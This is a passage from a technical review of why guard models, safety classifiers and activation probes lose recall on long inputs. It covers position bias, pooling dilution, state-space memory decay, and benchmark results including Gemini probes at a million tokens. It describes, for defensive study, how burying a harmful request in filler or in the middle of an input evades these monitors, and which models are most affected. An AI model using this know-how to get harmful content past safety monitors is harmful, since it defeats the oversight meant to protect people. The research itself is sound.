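Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, analysed decoders with random weights, which give every visible token about equal attention. Let $x$ be a token's position as a fraction of the input length. If information travels only through $H$ attention layers, the token's influence on the final activation is proportional to

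$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}.$$

With one layer, all positions have equal influence. With two, influence is 4.6 for a token 1% of the way through the input, 0.69 at the middle and 0.01 at 99%. This is the same advantage for early tokens as in over-squashing. Residual connections add a separate peak at the last token, because its vector can reach the output without averaging, but tokens in the middle have neither advantage.

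Chowdhury found the same U-shape in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model with inputs of 2,048 tokens. Removing the rotary encoding left the pattern almost unchanged. A trained version still had the U-shape, along with sharp peaks where one document ended and another began. Chowdhury measured how strongly each token can affect the final activation, not retrieval accuracy.

Position encodings contribute to position bias in trained models. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) describes how rotary encoding, which favours nearby tokens within a layer, competes with the growing influence of early tokens across layers. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) combines both effects with residual connections. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, its predictions of each token's influence were about 85% closer to the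 measurements than predictions that ignored residual connections or gave them a fixed strength.

The U-shape is not specific to attention either. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) found it in Falcon Mamba 7B, a language model that processes text step by step and has no attention layers.

An encoder-based safety classifier might not share a guard model's bias toward the start of the input. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) trained several kinds of network to recall lists. A network that read the list in order recalled the first items best, but T5, whose encoder can attend in both directions, was about equally likely to begin its recall anywhere in the list. This evidence is indirect, because recalling a list is a very different task from classification.

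A model's preference for certain positions also changes as its context window fills. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) asked six language models true-or-false questions about short passages placed at the start, middle or end of irrelevant text. The inputs filled from 6% to 100% of each model's window. The dip in accuracy for passages in the middle was strongest when inputs filled up to half the window. With longer inputs, accuracy at the start fell to the level of the middle or below, while accuracy at the end held up.

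### Where guard models miss passages

Chen and colleagues compared average recall for passages at the two ends of the input with average recall for passages one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way through. The advantage of the ends grew from 6.7 points at 256 words to 30.9 at 16,384 for prompts, and from 0.1 to 17.9 points for chatbot answers.

If the prompts were spread evenly over the five positions, putting every passage at an end would raise average recall by 4 points at 256 words and by 18.5 points at 16,384 words. The widening gap in recall between the middle and the ends would then account for about 14.5 points of the loss on prompts. Average recall on prompts and answers together fell by about 42 points over the same range, so passages at the ends probably became much harder to detect too.

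Distances not seen in training are a poor explanation for this pattern. Recall should then be lowest for passages at the start, which are farthest from the decision token, but it was higher there than in the middle. A passage at the end stays just as close to the decision token no matter how much filler comes before it.

In prompts, recall was higher at both ends than in the middle. In answers, it was highest at the start at every length, and in long answers it was no better at the end than in the middle. Chen and colleagues suggest that guard models check both ends of a user's message for instructions but classify an answer mainly by how it begins.

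The size of the effect also varies by model. On inputs of 8,192 and 16,384 words, recall at the ends exceeded recall in the middle by 44.1 points in NemotronReasoning, 38.0 in GuardReasoner and 37.6 in YuFeng-XGuard. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard and PolyGuard were much less sensitive to position. WildGuard and ShieldGemma missed nearly everything at every position.

At 32,768 words, the advantage of the ends across prompts and answers shrank from 24.4 to 17.1 points. Recall for passages at the end of prompts fell from 55.5% to 31.3%. Veseli and colleagues instead observed that the start became weaker while the end held up.

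Truncation of overlong prompts could explain the missed signals. In that case, recall for passages at the end would drop to the rate at which the model flags plain filler, while recall for passages at the start would stay the same. Unreadable outputs may also have contributed.

### Which guard models exceed their windows

The benchmark measures length in words, but windows are in tokens. English text has about 1.3 tokens per word, so 32,768 words is roughly 43,000 tokens, and 16,384 words is about 21,000. A guard model normally inherits its window from the language model on which it builds. The following table compares the windows of ten of the 13 guard models with their changes in recall:

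| Guard model | Base model | Window in tokens | Change in recall, 256 to 16,384 words | Change in recall, 16,384 to 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1 | 128,000 | −50.5 | −1.2 |
| NemotronGuard V2 | Llama 3.1 | 128,000 | −42.7 | +3.4 |
| NemotronGuard V3 | Llama 3.1 | 128,000 | −64.0 | +2.8 |
| GuardReasoner | Llama 3.1 | 128,000 | −38.2 | −5.7 |
| NemotronReasoning | Gemma 3 | 128,000 | −57.5 | −5.2 |
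| PolyGuard | Qwen2.5 | 32,000, or 128,000 with YaRN | −17.5 | −24.1 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | Qwen3 | 32,000, or 128,000 with YaRN | −32.9 | −17.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | Qwen3 | 32,000 | −25.0 | −29.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (strict) | Qwen3 | 32,000 | −57.0 | −9.2 |
| ShieldGemma | Gemma 2 | 8,000 | −41.5 | 0.0 |

Exceeding the window cannot explain the first five models' misses, because inputs of 32,768 words filled only about a third of their windows. These models lost an average of 51.7 points over the full range, slightly more than the 50.1 average for all 15 configurations.

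The inputs exceeded ShieldGemma's window by the widest margin. *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes the model as an adaptation of Gemma 2, which has a window of 8,192 tokens, or about 6,300 words (*Gemma 2*, 2024). But more than four-fifths of its performance loss had already occurred by 4,096 words, when the input still fit in the window. Half of Gemma 2's layers attend only to the last 4,096 tokens, so in those layers the decision token cannot directly attend to a passage near the start of an input that long.

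Inputs exceeded the original 32,000-token range of the four Qwen-based models somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 words. Chen and colleagues mention YaRN, with a factor of 4, only for PolyGuard and YuFeng-XGuard. At that factor, YaRN keeps the angles of a 43,000-token input within the trained range, but both models still lost a lot of recall.

vLLM's *Qwen3Guard Gen 8B* guide sets a limit of 32,768 tokens for Qwen3Guard-Gen, which the longest inputs exceed. The model still returned a readable verdict on every one of those inputs. Unless Chen and colleagues extended the model's range, the software must have either cut the text or run the model at positions beyond that range.

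### How much of the loss position can explain

The recall figures suggest that exceeding the original range does some harm. Between 4,096 and 16,384 words, PolyGuard's recall fell by an average of 6.3 points each time the length doubled, and Qwen3Guard-Gen's fell by 8.6. When the length doubled again to 32,768 words, their recall fell by 24.1 and 29.4 points respectively. GuardReasoner and YuFeng-XGuard both had a recall of about 50% at 16,384 words, but GuardReasoner, which was well within its window, lost only a third as much as YuFeng-XGuard in the next doubling.

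Dispersion could cause a similar drop even if every position were familiar. Each model's verdicts may start to change only after a certain amount of filler, and PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard-Gen may reach that point later than most. The window explanation does not fit Qwen3Guard-Stream well, since its losses shrank once inputs passed the limit. Running the same guard model with several rotation settings on the same inputs would separate the two causes better than comparing different models.

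Positions beyond the base model's range explain little of the average loss. Even if they caused the whole drop in the Qwen-based models between 16,384 and 32,768 words, they would account for only 7 of the 50.1 points lost across the 15 configurations. The average had already fallen by about 42 points at 16,384 words, where ShieldGemma was the only one of the ten models past its window.

The 17.9-point loss on repeated passages does not directly measure position effects either, because the last copy of the passage is always next to the decision token, at distances that also occur in short inputs. Unfamiliar distances cannot directly lower that copy's scores, but they can still do harm by disrupting attention sinks or raising the scores of distant tokens. The retrieval model with restarted positions collapsed, which shows that a large loss can occur without any unfamiliar positions.

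A base model's context window can be longer than the inputs used in safety training. Llama 3.1 can process 128,000 tokens, but a guard model built on it may have learned to recognise harm only in short conversations. The base model would then have been trained on the rotary position angles at 30,000 tokens, but the guard model would not have been trained to classify text at those positions.

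## Averaging: how a pooled representation hides a few tokens

A classifier that averages can miss a harmful request even if it scores every token correctly. Suppose that a probe gives each of 40 signal tokens a score of +10 and each filler token a score of −1, and flags an input if the average is above zero. For an input of $n$ tokens, the average is

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{40\cdot 10-(n-40)}{n} = -1+\frac{440}{n}.$$

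The probe's average score is +1.2 at 200 tokens, zero at 440 and −0.99 at 32,000, so the probe misses the request in every input of 440 tokens or more.

### A shifted score and a lost signal

If every filler token scored exactly −1, a lower threshold would solve the problem. A harmless input would average −1 at any length, and a harmful one would average −0.986 at 32,000 tokens, so a threshold of −0.99 would separate them.

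Real filler scores vary, which reduces accuracy in a way that changing the threshold can't fix. Suppose token scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 3. Replacing 40 filler tokens with the request adds 440 points to the total score, whatever the input's length. The standard deviation of the total is $3\sqrt n$, which grows from 42 points at 200 tokens to 537 at 32,000. Beyond about 21,500 tokens, the typical variation between harmless inputs is larger than the effect of the request.

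Whole documents also differ from one another. A chemistry textbook may score slightly higher on average than a cookbook, and a longer excerpt doesn't remove that difference. The last column of the table assumes that such differences have a standard deviation of only 0.05:

| Length in tokens | Average score with the request | Recall, threshold of zero | Recall, threshold reset for 1% false alarms | The same, if documents also differ |
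|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | +1.20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,024 | −0.57 | 0% | 99% | 96% |
| 4,096 | −0.89 | 0% | 49% | 22% |
| 32,768 | −0.99 | 0% | 6% | 2% |

Nearly all of the loss at 1,024 tokens comes from a shift that a new threshold corrects, but a new threshold recovers almost none of the loss at 32,768 tokens.

### Averaging scores, averaging vectors and using a decision token

If the classification head is linear, averaging token vectors gives the same result as averaging token scores. A more complex head can combine several features of the average vector, but that vector doesn't show which tokens they came from. Suppose one feature marks poisons and another marks requests for instructions. A text with both in one sentence could have the same average vector as a text with them 50 pages apart, unless the encoder had already combined them in a single token's vector.

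A decision token also receives an average, but attention sets the weights based on content. If a head gave the 40 signal tokens half its weight, the weighted average score in the example would be +4.5 however long the input was. Dispersion makes it harder to keep that much weight on the signal tokens. A guard model's verdict also combines many such averages.

### How strong a rare signal must be

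*High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (Barnfield, Cui and Lu, 2025) calculates how much attention can gain over a plain average. In the paper's model, an input has $L$ tokens, each a vector of independent standard normal values. Negative inputs contain only this noise. In positive inputs, $R$ tokens at random positions also have a signal $\theta\xi$ added to them, where $\xi$ is a fixed unit vector and $\theta$ is the signal strength. Along $\xi$, noise tokens have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and signal tokens have mean $\theta$.

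Mean pooling reduces the signal to $\theta R/L$ and the noise to $1/\sqrt L$. Dividing one by the other gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\theta R}{\sqrt L}.$$

If this ratio shrinks to zero as inputs get longer, even the best linear classifier on the average vector does no better than always guessing the more common class. With a fixed number of signal tokens, $\theta$ therefore has to grow like $\sqrt L$. Concatenating the token vectors instead of averaging them doesn't remove this requirement for a linear classifier, because the signal's position varies between inputs.

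The attention classifier scores each token with a query vector $q$, applies a softmax and classifies the weighted average. With $q = 0$, this is mean pooling. If $q$ points along $\xi$ and is long enough, almost all the weight goes to the token with the highest score, so the classifier only needs to detect whether that score is unusually high. The highest of $L$ noise scores is about $\sqrt{2\ln L}$, which grows very slowly with $L$. Barnfield and colleagues proved that the error can fall to zero if $\theta$ stays above this value by any constant factor greater than 1.

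The table shows both scales for one signal token. The last two columns apply the same model to find the strength that would bring the error down to 1% when half of the inputs are positive:

| Tokens | Mean pooling, $\sqrt L$ | Attention, $\sqrt{2\ln L}$ | Mean pooling, 1% error | Attention on the top token, 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 3.7 | 147 | 6.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 5.3 | 4,650 | 7.9 |

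The first two strengths are too weak for reliable detection. At 1,000 tokens and a strength of 31.6, the best mean-pooled classifier would be wrong 31% of the time.

A longer signal greatly helps mean pooling, because the signal strength required is inversely proportional to $R$. The probe from the start of this section fits the model with $R = 40$ and $\theta = 11/3$ (about 3.7). At 32,000 tokens, mean pooling with the best threshold would be wrong 34% of the time, while attention on the top token would be wrong about 1% of the time.

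These results rely on the favorable assumptions that the noise is independent and normally distributed and that the query is perfectly aligned with the signal. Real documents can contain many tokens that score almost as high as the signal. The proof also eliminates dispersion by letting the query grow without limit at each input length, which a trained attention head cannot do.

Barnfield and colleagues also studied whether training finds a good query. If all the parameters start at zero, the first training step leaves the query at zero, so the classifier still averages the tokens. That step partly aligns the final layer with the signal, but the alignment weakens like $1/\sqrt L$ as the input length $L$ grows. The second step uses this partial alignment to turn the query towards the signal.

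With enough examples and suitable learning rates, the query aligns almost perfectly with the signal. Otherwise it can be badly aligned or point away from the signal, and the attention classifier can then make more errors than plain averaging. The main simulations of trained classifiers used inputs of only 10 tokens, so they offer little evidence about training on long documents.

The softmax itself is important. Barnfield and colleagues also considered replacing it with a function that gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 based only on its own score. For a broad class of such functions, the required strength still grows like $\sqrt L$, because about half of the noise tokens have positive scores and keep a substantial weight. The proof assumes the same function at every length, so it doesn't rule out doing better with a cutoff that rises as the input grows.

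### Embeddings of long texts

Search systems use embeddings, single vectors that represent whole texts, and these can lose a sentence in much the same way. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, model a text as $k$ sentences with vectors of length 1, and its embedding as the direction of their average. Let $C_{\text{pair}}$ be the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between two sentences, and $C_{\text{mean}}$ the average distance between a sentence and the embedding. Their first theorem is

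$$C_{\text{mean}} = 1-\sqrt{1-\frac{k-1}{k}\,C_{\text{pair}}}.$$

The average distance from a sentence to the embedding is 0.05 for ten similar sentences ($C_{\text{pair}} = 0.1$) and 0.56 for ten very different ones ($C_{\text{pair}} = 0.9$). An embedding therefore represents individual sentences less accurately when the text is more varied.

An average over sentences can still hide what happens to a rare one. If a text has 999 identical harmless sentences and one unrelated harmful sentence, the harmful sentence's cosine similarity to the pooled embedding is only 0.001. But $C_{\text{pair}}$ is 0.002 and $C_{\text{mean}}$ is 0.001, which suggests almost no dilution.

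The second theorem shows that averaging each of $n$ vectors with $k$ others chosen at random moves the vectors closer together, and more so for larger $k$. This should make texts harder to tell apart, but the proven effect is small. Measured with dot products, the distance falls by at most $1/n$, or 1% for 100 vectors. The researchers argue that cosine distance shrinks more because averaging also shortens the vectors. A simulation with 100 random vectors in three dimensions shows the vectors clustering.

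The experiments used real embedding models, which encode a long text directly instead of averaging separate sentence vectors. Across five models and five collections of text, the researchers joined sentences in groups of ten and compared each joined text's embedding with the embeddings of its sentences. The joined text's embedding was farther from its sentences' embeddings when the sentences were more varied, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.99.

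To separate length from content, Gao and colleagues then lengthened each sentence in three ways: by repeating it, by adding the sentences that followed it, or by adding random sentences. They searched the lengthened texts with 1,000 of the original sentences. For one model, bge-large, on abstracts of research papers, these are the approximate shares of searches that ranked the text beginning with the query sentence first:

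| How the text was lengthened | 2 sentences | 10 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the sentence | 100% | 100% |
| Adding the following sentences | 72% | 42% |
| Adding random sentences | 72% | 57% |

Extra length without new content did almost no harm. Guard models showed a weaker version of this pattern, losing much less recall on repeated passages than on diluted ones. The paper describes random sentences as the most damaging, but at ten sentences the following sentences did more harm by this measure.

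That may be partly an effect of the test. Each sentence also appears in about nine other lengthened texts, and the test counts a search as a failure if it ranks one of those first. When a sentence is lengthened by adding the sentences that follow it, these other texts can share up to nine of their ten sentences with the right one. The figures therefore probably overstate how much information the embeddings lost. The experiments also changed the text but not the pooling rule, so they do not show how much of the loss comes from pooling rather than from the attention layers before it.

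### Fixed-size states

State-space models such as Mamba work without attention and store everything they keep from a text in a fixed-size state. In Falcon-Mamba 7B, each layer's state has 65,536 numbers, whether the model has read a paragraph or a book. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) describes this design as trading recall for constant computation per token.

At each token, the layer keeps part of its old state and adds something new:

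$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h_n = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(\prod_{i=j+1}^{n}\bar A_i\Big)\bar B_j x_j .$$

The final state is again a weighted sum over all tokens. At each step, the layer computes a gate from the current token. The gate controls how much of the old state the layer keeps, $\bar A_t$, and how much of the new token it adds, $\bar B_t$. A signal token's weight therefore depends on its own gate and the gates of all later tokens. If a layer keeps 99.9% of its state at each step, 37% of a token's contribution remains after 1,000 tokens and practically nothing after 32,000. If it keeps 99.99%, about 4% remains after 32,000.

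In *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) proved that in a broad class of state space models, a token's influence on a later output falls at least exponentially with distance. They also measured such a decline in Mamba models of several sizes. In a test of finding a statement planted in a document, Mamba-Codestral 7B succeeded less often when the statement was near the start, while position made little difference to Mistral 7B, a transformer.

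They also tested classifiers. Each network read an image as a sequence of 1,024 pixels and classified it into one of ten categories from a special token at the end. The researchers then added noise to the first or last 32 pixels. The figures are accuracy in percent:

| Network | No noise | Noise in the first 32 | Noise in the last 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.4 | 65.8 | 12.6 |
| RWKV | 47.4 | 46.6 | 15.0 |
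| H3 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 56.9 |
| Transformer | 58.0 | 44.7 | 53.5 |

All but the transformer are state-space or similar recurrent models. Mamba's classifications depended so heavily on the last pixels that noise there reduced its accuracy almost to the 10% expected from guessing. A harmful request at the start of a document might therefore have little effect on a Mamba-based classifier, although this experiment did not test rare signals.

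Slower decay is not a complete solution, because the state then also keeps more filler. Tong, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Gating*, analyzed a simplified model that has to retrieve the label of one earlier item. Without any decay, its error rate is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{\frac{d}{L}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the item vectors, $L$ is the number of other items and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 1,000 dimensions, the error is 0.08% with 100 other items, 16% with 1,000 and 43% with 32,000. As in mean pooling, the noise adds up while the signal stays the same. Decay limits the noise, but then the model can retrieve only items within a certain distance of the end. A longer memory extends that distance but lets in more noise.

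Decay can still make performance more stable on long inputs. *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) compared models on inputs longer than the 1,024 tokens used in training. The Mamba model's score on long-context tasks stayed between 10.2 and 11.2 from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, while the attention model's dropped to 3.6. The paper attributes the difference to unfamiliar positions in the attention model's input. But a model that relies mainly on recent text could also have stable scores, so they do not prove that early details survive.

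Rare kinds of token seem to be lost most often. Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, trained a decoder to reconstruct a text from Mamba's final state. With a 130-million-parameter model, the overlap between the original and the reconstruction fell from 98.6 out of 100 for texts of 4 tokens to 66.6 for texts of 256. On news text, the reconstructions omitted 50.8% of numbers, and those from a 1.4-billion-parameter model still omitted 22.7%. Numbers were also the word class with the rarest individual tokens in a sample of the training data. This could matter for a harmful request that depends on a quantity or an unusual chemical name.

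The study's text also reports that the state loses tokens at the start up to six times as often as tokens at the end, though a figure caption states the opposite. Some errors may come from the decoder instead of the state. Reconstructing a whole text is also much harder than retaining the fact that it contained something harmful.

The amount of information in an input matters separately from its length. *Overflow Prevention Enhances Long-Context Recurrent LLMs* (Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) tested Falcon-Mamba on inputs that contained between 15 and 160 facts, all padded to exactly 1,200 tokens, followed by a question about one of the facts. Accuracy was just over 80% with few facts and fell steeply as the number rose. The model had to store every fact because the question came last. The signal a safety classifier looks for can be fixed in advance, so the classifier could in principle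 store only that signal.

In practice, a model can fail to recall a fact from a long input even when the question comes first. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) tested two Mamba-2 models by naming a person and then giving them a long phone book from which to recall that person's number. Accuracy declined as the phone book grew. Putting the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books, even though the instructions had already identified that entry.

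The problem was in the gates. When Yarden and colleagues ran the unmarked version but gave the ten digits of the right number their gate values from the marked version, accuracy rose almost to the marked version's level. Increasing those gates further made retrieval nearly perfect. Without the marker, a token's activation took almost ten layers to clearly show that the token belonged to the right entry, and the gates took several more to reflect this. By then, some of the layers that should have stored the number had already processed it.

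A guard model built on Mamba could have the same difficulty if the safety policy comes first and a long document follows. An openly harmful word might act as its own marker, but if a request is harmful only in context, the model might detect the harm too late to store the request.

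## Taking the highest score: what it keeps and what it costs

When a classifier uses its highest token score instead of the mean, adding filler doesn't weaken the signal. The probe from the previous section scores signal tokens at +10 and filler at −1, so an input containing a signal token has a maximum of +10 at any length, while its mean falls below zero with enough filler. The disadvantage is that longer harmless inputs are more likely to cause false alarms, because real scores vary and each added token is another chance for a high one.

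### Rules that keep the high scores

Let $s_j$ be the score of token $j$, and let $s_{(1)}, s_{(2)}, \dots$ be the same scores sorted from highest to lowest. The plain maximum is $s_{(1)}$. Top-k, rolling-window and moving-average pooling are less sensitive to a single odd token:

$$f_{\text{top-}k} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_{(i)}, \qquad f_{\text{roll}} = \max_t \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=0}^{M-1} s_{t-i},$$

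$$f_{\text{EMA}} = \max_t m_t, \qquad m_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1}, \quad m_0 = 0 .$$

Top-k pooling averages the $k$ highest scores, wherever they occur. It avoids dilution only if $k$ stays constant as the input grows. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) compares a new detector of false statements in chatbot answers with an earlier one, HaMI, which averages the top 10% of token scores. In a 32,000-token input, the top 10% would be 3,200 tokens. The 40 tokens of a harmful request would make up little more than 1% of those, so most of the dilution would return.

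Rolling-window pooling averages every run of $M$ neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) introduced it for probes, with a window of 40 tokens. If token scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 3, as in the earlier example, the average of 10 filler tokens has a standard deviation of only 0.95. A 10-token window inside the harmful request still averages +10, which is 11.6 standard deviations above filler instead of 3.7. But if the evidence is a single word, it raises the window's average by only 1.1, which is hard to distinguish from noise, so the window should be no longer than the signal.

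The exponential moving average, or EMA, gives the current token a weight of $\alpha$ and shrinks the weight of older tokens at every step. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic proposed it in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* because mean probes did badly on long inputs. With their $\alpha = 0.5$, the last four tokens have 94% of the weight. They convert each score to a probability before averaging, so one token can raise an average of zero to at most 0.5. Reaching a threshold of 0.9 from zero would require at least four high-scoring tokens in a row.

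They trained this probe with ordinary averaging and changed the pooling only at test time. On a mixture of prompts about biological weapons and harmless ones, the mean probe did worse than a separate classifier that used 0.6% as much compute as the monitored model. With the EMA, the probe ranked between classifiers that used 2% and 9% of that model's compute. These results combine inputs of all lengths, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from long ones.

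### Why false alarms grow with length

Suppose that each harmless token has a probability $p$ of scoring above the threshold. If the errors are independent, a maximum flags a harmless input of $n$ tokens with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-pn} .$$

At one false alarm per million tokens, a harmless input of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of being flagged, one of 32,000 tokens has a 3% chance, and one of a million tokens has a 63% chance. Keeping that chance at 1% for million-token inputs would require a false-alarm rate of about one per 100 million tokens.

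A higher threshold achieves this, but it also lowers recall. The next table returns to the example with 40 signal tokens, a standard deviation of 3 and independent, normally distributed scores. The recall figures use a threshold reset at each length to give 1% false alarms:

| Length in tokens | Recall, mean | Recall, maximum | Threshold for the maximum | False alarms if the maximum keeps its 200-token threshold |
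|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 100% | 10.7 | 1% |
| 4,096 | 49% | 100% | 12.7 | 19% |
| 32,768 | 6% | 98% | 14.0 | 81% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 65% | 15.8 | 100% |

The threshold only has to rise from 10.7 to 15.8 as the input grows 5,000-fold. At a million tokens, each signal token has less than a 3% chance of exceeding the threshold, but at least one of the 40 usually does. The last column shows the results when a developer sets the threshold on short texts and never changes it.

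The result depends heavily on how often filler produces extreme scores. If the scores had the same average and standard deviation but followed a double-exponential distribution, which has more extreme values, the threshold at 32,768 tokens would have to be about 29. Recall would then drop from 98% to about 1%, lower than with the mean. Averaging over short windows also helps here because it makes extreme values rarer.

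Independence is also a strong assumption, because neighbouring tokens have similar content and high scores therefore tend to come in runs. If they always came in runs of 10, one high score per million tokens would mean one run per 10 million, and the false alarm rate for a million-token input would be 10% instead of 63%.

### How weak a signal any method can find

The maximum is close to the best possible rule for very rare signals, but not for more common ones. The statistician Yuri Ingster, in work from the 1990s, and David Donoho and Jiashun Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, worked out where the limit lies. In their model, a harmless input has $n$ independent standard normal scores. In a positive input, about $R$ of the scores, at random positions, have an average of $\theta$ instead of 0. They write

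$$R = n^{1-\beta}, \qquad \theta = \sqrt{2r\ln n},$$

so a larger $\beta$ means a rarer signal and a larger $r$ a stronger one. For $\beta$ between ½ and 1, the detection boundary is

$$\rho(\beta) = \begin{cases} \beta-\tfrac12 & \text{if } \tfrac12<\beta\le\tfrac34,\\[2pt] \big(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\,\big)^2 & \text{if } \tfrac34<\beta<1. \end{cases}$$

If $r$ is below $\rho(\beta)$, no method, even one given $R$ and $\theta$, beats guessing as $n$ grows. If $r$ is above it, the best method's error falls to zero.

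The corresponding limit for the maximum is easy to derive. The highest of $n$ noise scores is about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, and the highest of $R$ signal scores is about $\theta + \sqrt{2\ln R}$. The signal stands out if

$$\theta > \sqrt{2\ln n}-\sqrt{2\ln R} .$$

This is exactly the lower line of the boundary, so the maximum is as good as any method when $R$ is below $n^{1/4}$, or about 32 tokens in a million. With more signal tokens, Donoho and Jin's method, higher criticism, can find weaker signals than the maximum can. It checks whether an unusual number of scores are moderately high, even if none is extreme.

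A sum needs the same strength as mean pooling, roughly $\sqrt n/R$. For a million tokens, the approximate strengths are:

| Signal tokens | Needed by a sum | Needed by a maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5.3 |
| 40 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The sum becomes better than the maximum at around $\sqrt n$ signal tokens, which is 1,000 in a million-token input but only 20 in a 400-token conversation. The right choice therefore depends on how much of the text contributes evidence.

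The boundary assumes that the signal tokens are scattered at random, but the words of a harmful request are usually next to each other. A 40-token window that covers the whole request makes the signal $\sqrt{40}$, or about 6.3, times as strong relative to the noise. Taking the highest-scoring window can then detect a signal with a strength of about 0.8, while a maximum over single tokens needs 2.5. Real gains are smaller because the noise in neighbouring tokens is correlated.

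### Gemini probes on inputs of a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues tested several of these rules at this scale. They trained their probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash on 3,175 examples, none of which was a long prompt. For each design, they trained 100 probes from random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error.

To make long test prompts, the researchers asked Gemini to recall GitHub code repositories related to a request, then filled nearly the whole context window with that code. The harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. The attacks were built in a similar way, with the harmful request placed at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. A 40-token request would make up about 0.004% of such an input.

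All figures are in percent. "At test time" means that the researchers trained the probe with one pooling rule and tested it with another:

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 13.7 | 1.1 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Mean probe, EMA at test time | 11.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 13.5 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 0.3 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
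| Attention probe, maximum at test time | 8.4 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 44.0 |
| Trained maximum | 15.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Trained maximum, 20 heads | 9.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 82.1 |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6 | 0.3 | 6.1 | 0.7 |

The mean and attention probes perform about as well as the others on short prompts but miss nearly every attack in long ones. Changing only the pooling rule at test time almost eliminates the misses but produces many false alarms, as the theory predicts. Of the probes in the table, only the rolling attention probe keeps both error rates at or below 3%. It misses fewer long attacks than Gemini 2.5 Flash but flags slightly more harmless prompts.

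There are few long attacks. Kramár and colleagues removed those whose requests also appeared in the training data, and the miss rates in the table all correspond to whole numbers out of 231. The rolling attention probe therefore missed 7 attacks, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14, and the trained maximum missed 1. Differences of a few attacks could be due to chance, but the gap between the rolling attention probe's 7 misses and the attention probe's 203 could not.

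The paper's explanation of the attention probe's failure does not match these results. Kramár and colleagues write that its softmax weighting "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts", which means too many false alarms. In their table, however, the probe flagged none of the 812 long harmless prompts and missed most of the attacks. Dilution would cause such misses, and the researchers add that taking a maximum prevents dilution.

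The attention probe raised no false alarms, so its threshold may also have been too high for long inputs, and a lower one might catch some of the attacks it missed. Softmax pooling can work at this length, since an attention probe trained on long inputs missed only 1.3% of the long attacks.

The rolling attention probe's 3.0% miss rate and 1.2% false-positive rate are likewise only one possible compromise. When Kramár and colleagues gave misses a fifth of the weight in choosing the probe and its threshold, the probe they chose missed 10.0% of the long attacks and flagged 0.4% of the long harmless prompts.

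### How the rolling attention probe works

Kramár and colleagues selected this probe for their further experiments. It processes an input in five steps:

1. A small two-layer network turns each token's activation $x_j$ into a shorter vector $y_j$.
2. Each of ten heads computes two numbers for every token: a value $v\cdot y_j$, which is the evidence for an attack, and an attention score $q\cdot y_j$, which determines how much that evidence counts.
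3. For every window of ten neighbouring tokens, a head averages the values, weighting each by the exponential of its attention score:

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q\cdot y_j}\,(v\cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q\cdot y_j}} .$$

4. The probe keeps the highest window average and discards the rest.
5. It adds up the results of the heads and compares the total with the threshold.

The denominator includes only the ten tokens in the window, so text elsewhere in the input cannot reduce the signal's weight. A signal token with a score gap of 4 gets 86% of the weight in a ten-token window, but would get about 0.005% in an ordinary attention probe among a million equal filler tokens.

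The averaging probably also explains why this probe has fewer false alarms than a plain maximum. Unless a harmless token with an unusually high value also gets much of the weight in its window, its neighbours pull the average down. When Kramár and colleagues replaced the rolling average with a maximum over single tokens at test time, misses on long attacks fell from 7 to 4, while false alarms rose from 10 to 15. Those differences are too small to show which version is better.

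### What causes the false alarms

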